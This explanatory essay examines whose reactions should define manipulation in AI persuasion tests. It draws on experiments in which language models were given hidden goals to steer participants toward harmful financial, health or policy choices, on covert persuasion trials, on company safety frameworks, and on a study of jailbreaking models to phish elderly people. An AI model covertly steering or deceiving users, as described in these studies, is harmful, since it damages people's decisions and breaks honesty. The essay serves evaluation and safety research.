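# Which human population should define manipulation when evaluating AI persuasion

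## What does it mean to choose a population for a manipulation test?

A manipulation test is meant to determine whether an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes what people believe or do by illegitimate means. AI companies and government institutes run these tests because so many people now take advice from such systems about money, health and politics. In a typical experiment, some people talk with the model, others do not, and the researchers compare how many in each group changed their minds or made a particular choice. The result describes only the people who took part, and a different group might have been influenced much less or much more by the same conversations. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on whose reactions are considered. Whoever runs the test has to choose a reference population: the people, real or imagined, whose reactions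 determine whether the system counts as manipulative.

### Persuasion, manipulation and what a test can measure

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A doctor who explains a trial result persuades, and so does a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning instead of informing it, so the salesman manipulates but the doctor does not. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt is another, and it can work without creating a false belief. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, draws these distinctions, and later researchers at the company have kept them.

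There is no universally accepted definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each group has difficult cases. Nagging and peer pressure are open and need not involve false beliefs, yet people commonly call them manipulative. A gruesome picture of the effects of smoking works on the emotions but is not obviously manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly objects that the bypassing-reason criterion misses real cases of manipulation and includes innocent ones, such as trusting what another person tells you. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divided manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and found difficulties in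 measuring each. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The definition above is therefore a working one, and some cases will remain borderline whichever population a tester picks.

Testers can measure what the model does or how it affects people. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with a model, compared with a control group. A participant who changed her mind because of a good argument raises efficacy as much as one who gave in to a guilt trip, so high efficacy shows that the model influenced people, but not necessarily that it manipulated them. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues,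 2026) calls its measure "persuasive efficacy".

Efficacy also differs from most of what engineers measure about software because it depends on the person using the system. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen defined influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. Gausen pointed out that how well an argument works depends on who the user is, what they already thought and the context in which they read it. Automated checks can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but they cannot measure their effect on people.

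The "otherwise" in that definition does a lot of work. People change their minds all the time without a chatbot's help, as Carroll and colleagues note, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame the model for too much. The better comparison is with what the same person would have done without the model. Nobody can observe that for an individual, so experimenters assign people at random to talk with the model or not, and compare the two groups. The difference between the groups is the average effect, and it is a weighted sum:

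average effect = (share of group A × effect in group A) + (share of group B × effect in group B) + …

The effect within each group depends on the model and the people in that group, while the shares depend only on whom the researchers recruited. Changing the shares changes the average, even if every individual reacts as before. In practice, Akbulut and colleagues got different results in Britain, the United States and India from nearly the same experiment.

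An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps one user reflect on a worry and leads another to seek reassurance repeatedly. The average of the two effects may be close to zero.

### The candidate populations

The obvious choice is all users on average, which is also what a tester tends to get by not choosing. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), a language model rated the safety of health and financial advice from three chatbots. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") when the model knew nothing about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it also saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers concluded that rating advice without context implicitly assumes an "average user". They did not validate the ratings against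 a large set of human judgements, so the size of the gap deserves little weight, but its direction was the same for all three chatbots and both subjects. The study was about bad advice rather than manipulation, which the researchers list among the "universal" risks that apply to every user. But testing for manipulation without regard to the user would be safe only if all people were about equally easy to manipulate.

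A tester can instead look at the average member of a vulnerable group or of a product's target group. For a homework tutor, that would be an ordinary child rather than the most credulous one. Testing a vulnerable group requires deciding who is vulnerable. Palmer and Hedberg, in *The ethics of marketing to vulnerable populations*, describe an influential answer by the business ethicist George Brenkert. On his account, the "specially vulnerable" have a physical, cognitive, motivational or social weakness (such as an allergy, senility, grief or poverty), they have it largely through no doing of their own, and it exposes them to more harm from others than normal adults face. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) instead proposes treating vulnerability as a situation a user is in, which avoids having to judge what kind of person the user is. The choice of definition affects recruitment. A researcher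 can find people over 75 through a survey company, but people in the middle of a crisis are much harder to find, and experimenting on them may well be wrong.

The most susceptible individuals are another candidate. They are defined by how strongly they react, so they may not share an age, an illness or any other trait that a recruiter could screen for. Among enough users, somebody will react badly to almost any reply, so a rule based on this population needs a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, such as the most susceptible one in a thousand.

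Finally, a tester can leave the audience out and judge only what the model does. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) do this in *It's the Thought that Counts*. One model is instructed to persuade, a second plays the user, and a third decides whether each message from the first is an attempt to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues score attempts because one that fails on one listener may still work on another audience, or harm vulnerable people. The test counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so its results matter mainly when the topic is harmful, such as recruitment to terrorism. Work in ethics also supports judging the attempt. Most philosophers who write on manipulation think it can be wrong even when it benefits its target, and on that view a tester does not need to show that anyone was harmed. Palmer and Hedberg take a somewhat similar position. They reject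 Brenkert's special standard for marketing to the vulnerable, and treat deceptive and manipulative marketing as already immoral, whoever it targets.

But evaluators probably can't remove the audience completely. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs partly as ones "likely to convince" users and likely to degrade their decision-making, and both likelihoods depend on who the users are. They also hold that a sound argument in jargon the listener cannot follow is not rational persuasion and shades into manipulation. An argument in accounting jargon would then be fair to an accountant but not to a client who can't follow it. Anyone judging conduct therefore still has some listener in mind, even if they haven't specified who it is.

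### Participants in a study and the imagined person in court

Courts had to decide whose reactions count long before chatbots existed, but the consumer they describe can be mistaken for a real person. Study participants are real people with particular ages, habits and moods, and their reactions yield an estimate with a margin of error. A court usually works with an imagined person, called the reasonable consumer in the United States and the average consumer in the European Union, where that consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. These standards express how much care courts expect people to take, which may be a good deal more than real users take.

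"Average" has two meanings here. The average effect is calculated across all participants, including those who were tired, trusting or not reading closely. The average consumer is a standard, and may be more careful than most of the people in the sample. If a third of the participants fell for a false deadline, a court could still hold that the average consumer would have seen through it, without contradicting the test result. Similarly, a small average effect among paid volunteers is evidence about those volunteers. Applying it to a legal or ethical standard requires an argument that the volunteers resemble the person the standard describes in the respects that matter.

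### Being moved more and losing more

Susceptibility is how strongly a given influence changes a given person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues list factors that affect it, including age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message. Vulnerability is broader, covering traits and circumstances that make a person easier to influence as well as those that make the consequences worse. Susceptibility and vulnerability often occur together, and writers confuse them, but they are distinct.

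El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI system that persuades its users to count calories. One user reaches a healthy weight, while another, who was already underweight, loses more. Both may have been equally easy to persuade. Poverty, which is on Brenkert's list, can have a similar effect. A poor person may be as sceptical of a sales pitch as a rich one and still suffer far more from the same bad purchase. An experiment that recorded only changes of mind would show nothing unusual about either the underweight user or the poor person. Risk assessors deal with this by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm separately and then combining them, and Kempermann and colleagues built their safety scores on that method.

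### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and each must decide whether to take a harmful option, such as a bad loan. In every group, 10% would take the loan without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot pushes some others into taking it.

| Group | Users | Harmful choices without the model | Effect of the model (percentage points) | Extra harmful choices |
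|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 95,000 | 1 | 9,500 |
| Vulnerable | 49,000 | 4,900 | 5 | 2,450 |
| Highly susceptible | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.235 | 12,350 |

If a regulator allows an effect of at most 2 percentage points, the model passes when judged on all users, with an effect of 1.235 points. It fails when judged on the vulnerable group, and also on the highly susceptible, where its effect is twenty times the limit. A tester who looks only at conduct would not need the table's figures, and would fail the model if it sold the loans with false deadlines and pass it if it gave honest reasons.

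The average effect barely reflects harm to the smallest group. If the model led all 1,000 highly susceptible users to take the loan, the extra harmful choices in that group would rise from 400 to 900, but the average effect would rise only from 1.235 to 1.285 points, and the model would still pass comfortably.

But ordinary users are so numerous that they make 9,500 of the 12,350 extra harmful choices, about 77%. If a company protected both smaller groups perfectly and changed nothing else, all 9,500 would still occur, yet the remaining effect, 1 point among ordinary users, would be within the limit on any of these tests.

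These counts weight every bad loan equally. Suppose a bad loan costs an ordinary or highly susceptible user £100, but costs a vulnerable user, who has no savings, £1,000. The vulnerable group then bears £2.45 million of the £3.44 million in extra losses, or about 71%. The model increases a highly susceptible user's chance of taking a bad loan by eight times as much as a vulnerable user's, yet the expected extra loss is £40 for the highly susceptible user and £50 for the vulnerable one.

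## Whom do current AI evaluations test?

Evaluators of real models mostly test people who signed up for an online study, or they test nobody and have a second language model play the user. They usually report one figure for all participants, or at best one per country, and have nothing like the table above. Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on more than 10,000 people and set a threshold at which it considers a model dangerously manipulative, but it hasn't specified whose reactions count.

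### Crowd-workers in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Of these, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

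Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, they rated their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they said how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they rated which of two food supplements sounded better. About a third then read information cards, while the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one of the options. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they left the method to the model and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

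Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. They could commit in principle, such as by signing a petition or asking to talk with an adviser, and they could put a small bonus towards a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told the participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened when someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped when someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. They report the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96 (316 divided by 328). Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives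 odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is 4.76. In percentage terms, 49% of people under explicit steering strengthened their belief, compared with 17% of card readers, a difference of 32 points.

In the table, the figure before each slash is for explicit steering and the figure after it is for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
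|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs most in finance and least in health, where under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Behaviour generally changed less than belief. In finance, 62% of participants under explicit steering invested their bonus, compared with 52% of card readers. In health, the model had no detectable effect on behaviour.

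The cards, like the model, favoured one option, so the odds ratios measure the effect of a conversation relative to that of biased cards. People who would give way to either add nothing to the difference between the groups, and some very suggestible people may be among them. The cards changed more minds in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, than in finance or public policy. This may partly explain why the model looked weakest in health.

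In the public policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity. They used a language model to check every reply for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Someone who judged only conduct would have rated the two versions of the tested model very differently, but none of the four public policy outcomes differed detectably between them in these participants.

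A count of cues also depends on the reactions of the people who decide what is a cue. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, all university professors. On borderline cases it matched the human raters only 57% of the time. When experts reviewed a small number of those cases, they agreed only slightly with the judging model (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and no better than chance with laypeople (−0.05). Experts and ordinary users may differ about what is manipulative, and if so, a test of conduct has to choose between them.

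### What the country comparison shows

Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the United States on each outcome in each subject, and 22 of the 24 tests showed a significant difference. The UK and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the appendix (the main text gives 9 of 14). The researchers conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another.

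That is probably right, but the tests support it less directly than they appear to. They pool the experimental conditions, apparently including the participants who read cards, so they compare how often people in each country changed their minds or gave up money, not how much the model added. The results would look the same if Indian participants were more willing to donate regardless of what they had just read. The materials also differed, since each country had its own policy proposals and India had its own funds.

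No single country was consistently the most easily influenced. In health and public policy, the Indian participants were more likely than the others to make both kinds of commitment but less likely to strengthen their beliefs, so which country appears most susceptible depends on whether a tester measures behaviour or belief.

The odds ratios in the table combine data from all three countries. India accounts for 27% of the participants and has roughly that weight in the results, regardless of its share of the model's users.

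Country is also the only participant characteristic the researchers use to break down the outcomes. The appendices give no results by age, education or AI literacy, although the researchers collected some of the relevant information. After the task, participants answered 12 questions about their awareness and use of AI, and those in the finance experiments also answered three standard questions on interest, inflation and diversification. Comparing the model's effects on people who did and did not understand inflation would be very relevant to investment advice. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data, so others may be able to make this comparison. Talking with the model beforehand may have influenced participants' answers about AI but is unlikely to have changed their understanding of inflation.

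The researchers leave the study of manipulation that exploits vulnerable populations to future work. They also hold that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so the experiments gave everyone low-stakes choices.

### Smaller and healthier samples

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to testing harmful advice, though only in imaginary situations. Each of their 233 participants played someone with an assigned problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget in the financial scenarios or dealing with criticism at work in the emotional ones. Participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, then talked with an AI assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

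The assistant was one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option. Its imaginary reward was 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same goal and reward, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

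In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one (the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics barely changed these rates.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, the manipulative assistant produced more harmful switches than the neutral one, by about 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones. This small difference gives little support to their conclusion that people are more susceptible in financial decisions. They based that conclusion on harmful switches being more common in the financial scenarios, but this was also true with the neutral assistant.

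These are large effects, but the sample was selective. Sabour and colleagues advertised on the Chinese social network WeChat and on Prolific, a British crowdsourcing platform. They accepted adults who had already used AI assistants and had no current physical or mental illness. Participants were about 31 on average, and more than 70% reported undergraduate or postgraduate education. The health screening was reasonably intended to protect people from distress, but it also removed some of the people for whom bad emotional advice would matter most. For example, one of the emotional scenarios was about low self-esteem, but the screening was meant to exclude anyone with a current diagnosis of depression.

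The researchers looked for traits that went with harmful choices. In the financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem did worse. In the emotional ones, people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms did better. Both findings are weak evidence so far, because the analysis covered 27 background factors in each type of scenario, 54 in all. Two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance, and two did. The analysis also pooled all three assistants when estimating how each trait related to choices, so it could not distinguish people who are easier to manipulate from people who choose badly even with neutral help.

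A more recent experiment used a still narrower group. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. This was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. Participants were 19 to 54 years old, with an average age of about 29, and all had used chatbots before. A third had a background in computer science and a fifth in healthcare.

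Each participant completed twelve tasks with neutral or manipulative replies. Asif and colleagues scored their reactions on an index from 0 to 1 that combines compliance, trust and emotional response. Replies that invoked experts or officials scored highest, at 0.58, against 0.22 for neutral replies. Appeals to urgency, to what most people do and to the common good fell in between. Some of the effect remained a week later.

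So even well-educated people familiar with chatbots responded to a false air of authority. The study had no other group for comparison, so it cannot show whether everyone else would respond more strongly. The index is also hard to translate into harm, because the same score could reflect many bad decisions or only a shift in trust. Asif and colleagues warn that their sample does not fully capture cultural differences in how people respond to authority and social pressure.

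In the talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen described randomised trials with larger samples, nearly 100,000 participants in total. About 77,000 took part in a study of persuasion, and 16,000 played games in which the AI tried to extract secrets from them. Another 3,500 spent a month using chatbots that varied in how companionable they were, and sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Samples of this size could in principle support separate estimates for fairly small groups, but Gausen gave results only for participants as a whole.

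### Simulated users

According to Gausen, the most common tests of influence involve no people. Some check whether a model refuses requests to influence someone. Others have it talk to a simulated user, as Kowal and colleagues did. Evaluators can run such tests often and cheaply. But whoever writes the simulated user's instructions has to decide what kind of person to simulate, and that choice is easy to overlook.

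Alongside their human experiments, Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with four types of simulated participant, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance to advice. The most pliable type knows little about the subject and tends to accept the assistant's suggestions. Yet the published instructions for all four types describe someone who is interested in the arguments, wants to reason them through and asks follow-up questions. None is described as frightened, lonely, confused or in a hurry. If manipulation works by bypassing reasoning, it is odd to simulate only people who like to reason, though the choice is reasonable for a debate about public policy.

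The model also appeared to behave differently with simulated users. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies to them with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering, each more than twice the rate with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Another possible reason is that the researchers could prompt the model to behave more adversarially when no real person would read its replies. If the first explanation is right, even a model's propensity to manipulate depends partly on whom it is talking to.

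Other benchmarks score the model without regard to the listener's reaction. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six models in six simulated settings, including bargaining, a debate and a used-car sale. Their poster describes no human participants. A model that advertises 90,000 km for a car that has done 150,000 km has distorted a fact, whether or not the buyer believes it. Scoring the distortion itself avoids having to imagine a typical buyer. This method works less well for guilt or flattery, where there may be no false statement to check.

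Zaman and colleagues then ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of the first five settings. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the car sale. Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, so this result is suggestive at best, but it fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that effects in one subject did not predict those in another.

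How much manipulation would help the model succeed mattered most in the debate, the car sale and a committee setting. If that also holds in conversations with people, the choice of simulated user matters even for a test of conduct. A simulated user who agrees with everything would give the model little reason to manipulate, so the test could miss manipulation that a hesitant customer would provoke.

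### What the companies' safety documents specify

Companies use frameworks to decide, based on test results, whether to release a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks, with a "critical capability level" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still calls this level exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale".

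The definition refers to contexts and the scale of harm, but not to a population. Because it is based on total harm, in practice it probably gives more weight to harms that affect many people. For biological and similar weapons, and for models that might escape human control, Google DeepMind has also defined a lower level meant to catch significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation. A model that badly harmed a small group by manipulating them might therefore never reach the defined level, although the company states that it handles less severe risks through other safety practices.

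Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the level to Gemini 3 Pro. The model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It stayed below the "alert threshold", which the company sets lower than the critical level as an early warning. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. It also cleared the model in the other risk areas and judged it acceptable for release.

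The company based this judgement on outcomes rather than the rate of manipulative cues, because the framework concerns what a model can cause. Akbulut and colleagues describe their paper as a fuller account of the methods behind these results, so the judgement relied on the reactions of paid online participants. Nobody seems to have argued that these were the right people to protect, and they became the reference population more or less by default because an experiment could recruit them.

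Comparing a new model with earlier ones can also miss a strong effect on a small group, because the new model would show no increase if an earlier model already had the same effect. The alert threshold is a separate check, but it would detect the effect only if the evaluators measured that group or the effect was large enough to change the average.

Other companies also treat manipulation as a safety issue. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks as capabilities that have both good and bad uses. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents.

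In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, an article that accompanied the study by Akbulut and colleagues, King (2026) wrote that Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be easier to influence. These tests would look at how susceptibility depends on the situation rather than on the type of person. But if the company recruited participants from the same platforms, the results would show how crowd-workers react when their deeply held beliefs are discussed.

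## How much do people differ in how easily they are persuaded?

If everyone reacted to chatbots in much the same way, testing them on crowd-workers would give companies average results close to those for other people. Research on political persuasion provides considerable evidence that people do react similarly when the persuasion concerns policy. There is less evidence on scams, money and emotional decisions, and some of it suggests that people differ more in these areas, though not always in the ways a tester would expect.

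### Persuasion in parallel

For his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2016) examined 20 experiments on political attitudes and found no group that moved away from the information it received. He divided the participants by demographic traits, by their earlier opinions and by combinations of the two. He was testing the common belief that political arguments backfire, so that the same evidence convinces supporters and hardens opponents. In most cases the changes in attitude lasted at least ten days. Coppock later called this shared movement "persuasion in parallel", also the title of his book. A supporter might move from 80 to 85 out of 100 and an opponent from 20 to 25, so that both move towards the evidence and still disagree as much as before.

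Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) found that effects were mostly similar in size across groups, with some exceptions. They used 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative samples and then repeated on convenience samples, and split the 101,745 responses into 16 subgroups by background characteristics. They think the similarity across subgroups partly explains why convenience samples tend to give about the same average effect as representative ones. This similarity is probably the best defence of testing on crowd-workers.

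The defence has limits because similar group averages do not imply similar individuals. If one person in a hundred were extremely suggestible in every age group, all age groups would show the same average effect, and a comparison by age would not reveal these people. Researchers cannot observe the effect on a single individual, so they find only differences that correlate with a trait they recorded. The experiments also measured political attitudes in surveys, where participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

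### Three large experiments with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the study of about 77,000 people that Gausen described. UK adults from Prolific rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, then talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The statements covered 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved by 9.4 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2.

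People who initially disagreed may have shifted more because they had more room to move, not because they were more suggestible. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80. Initial disagreement also depends on the issue and is not a fixed trait, since the same person can disagree with the model about rent control and agree with it about railways. Hackenburg and colleagues' main results do not break the effect down by age or education.

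In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the United States, participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris after a conversation in her favour than after one in favour of Donald Trump. The equivalent effect for Trump was about 2 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects ranged from 6 to 10 points.

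Supporters of the rival candidates changed their intended votes by similar amounts in the United States and Canada, although the US analysis was exploratory (not planned in advance). The US conversations changed candidate preferences mostly among people who opposed the model's candidate, but made people more likely to vote mostly among those who already supported that candidate. The increase in likelihood of voting was 5.2 points among Harris supporters who were not yet certain to vote, compared with 0.5 points among those who had already put their chances at 100%. This comparison was also exploratory, and people already at 100% could not go higher.

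Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant, and the topics varied in how strongly people held opinions on them. When the human and AI opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. It raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, with a wide margin of error (26% to 161%). Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The experiment tested whether personal data helps the persuader, so it does not show which kinds of people are more easily persuaded.

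### What personalisation does and does not reveal

Other researchers have found smaller gains from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on data such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points to the effect on average, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles did significantly better.

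People could differ considerably in how easily they are persuaded even though the gains are small. In the invented example below, a model can use an economic argument or a moral one on two people, Anna and Ben.

| Case | Effect on Anna | Effect on Ben | Average with a random argument | Average with the best argument for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is more susceptible | 2 points from either | 20 points from either | 11 | 11 |
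| They respond to different arguments | 20 from economic, 2 from moral | 2 from economic, 20 from moral | 11 | 20 |

In the first case, Ben is ten times as susceptible as Anna, but personalisation adds nothing. In the second, they are equally susceptible overall, and personalisation nearly doubles the effect. Personalisation experiments therefore measure whether different arguments work on different people. A small gain from personalisation is compatible with large differences in how easily people are persuaded.

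A small gain from giving a chatbot the user's profile is weak evidence that people respond to the same arguments. A chatbot without a profile can still adjust to the user's replies, so the comparison condition already includes some tailoring. The model may also have used the profile badly. The profiles in these experiments contained opinions and ordinary demographic facts, so we can't infer much about a model that has information about its user's grief or debt.

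### Subgroups in ordinary use

A more recent experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), compared subgroups directly. It recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Others kept the normal chatbot for eight more weeks, and some of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

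The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

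Velez and colleagues planned their main subgroup comparisons in advance. The covert effect was larger among the heaviest users of the platform and among people who had previously used AI a moderate amount, but most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations, nearly three times as much as those who did not (0.021), but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.38). That p-value implies that the two groups would have had to differ by about 0.09 standard deviations to reach significance. This is more than twice the average effect, so the experiment could have missed a difference that was large relative to that average.

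One group may move more than another without being easier to persuade. In an unplanned comparison, people who had opposed basic income moved more under covert persuasion than people who had supported it (0.057 against 0.022), while supporters moved more in the open conversation (0.42 against 0.22). Velez and colleagues found that the chatbot had more natural openings to praise the policy than to criticise it, so it raised the subject more often with opponents. Opponents' greater exposure probably explains at least some of the difference under covert persuasion.

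### Trust in AI, and warnings

People with little trust in AI may need protection from manipulation too, because AI can still persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments, with 2,594 participants, in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Among those with low trust in AI (one standard deviation below the mean), the conversation reduced belief by 10.7 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. Higher trust may have modestly increased the effect. The analysis was unplanned, though fairly large. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent result from an experiment on 955 people, which found no significant difference in the effect when the same kind of chatbot was presented as a human expert.

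Beliefs about AI mattered more clearly in a task where participants had little except the AI's advice to go on. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. A participant who rated the AI's accuracy 30 points higher than another gave its recommendation about 0.10 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. One who was 30 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.08 less. Older and younger participants did not clearly differ. Giving more weight to a source you think is accurate is reasonable, so this susceptibility is a weakness only if the source is worse than you think or is trying to mislead you.

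Susceptibility can also change quickly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand gave people short warnings about AI in two experiments with 3,208 participants. The warnings reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by about 48%. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them cut the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3.

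These differences are larger than most of those between groups of people in the political experiments, and they also affect how a tester should interpret a result. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so an unsuspecting user of the same age, education and politics might be considerably easier to influence.

### Older people and scams

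Age is the trait people most often associate with being easy to deceive. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written scam emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

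This shows that AI-written scams can work on older people, but not that they work better on them than on anyone else, because the experiment had no younger group. Using a group from another study for comparison would be misleading. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-written emails, compared with 12% for ordinary control emails. The gap between that 54% and the 11% is not evidence that older people are harder to fool, because the two studies used different emails and different samples.

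Earlier research on phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away information) has produced conflicting findings about age. Among the experiments that *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) reviews, Taib and colleagues found older people more susceptible, Parsons and colleagues found that susceptibility fell with age, and Musuva and colleagues found no difference. Another experiment in the review, on 158 people, suggests that the findings may partly depend on the kind of email used. Older participants were most susceptible to emails that appealed to returning a favour, and younger participants to emails that made something seem scarce.

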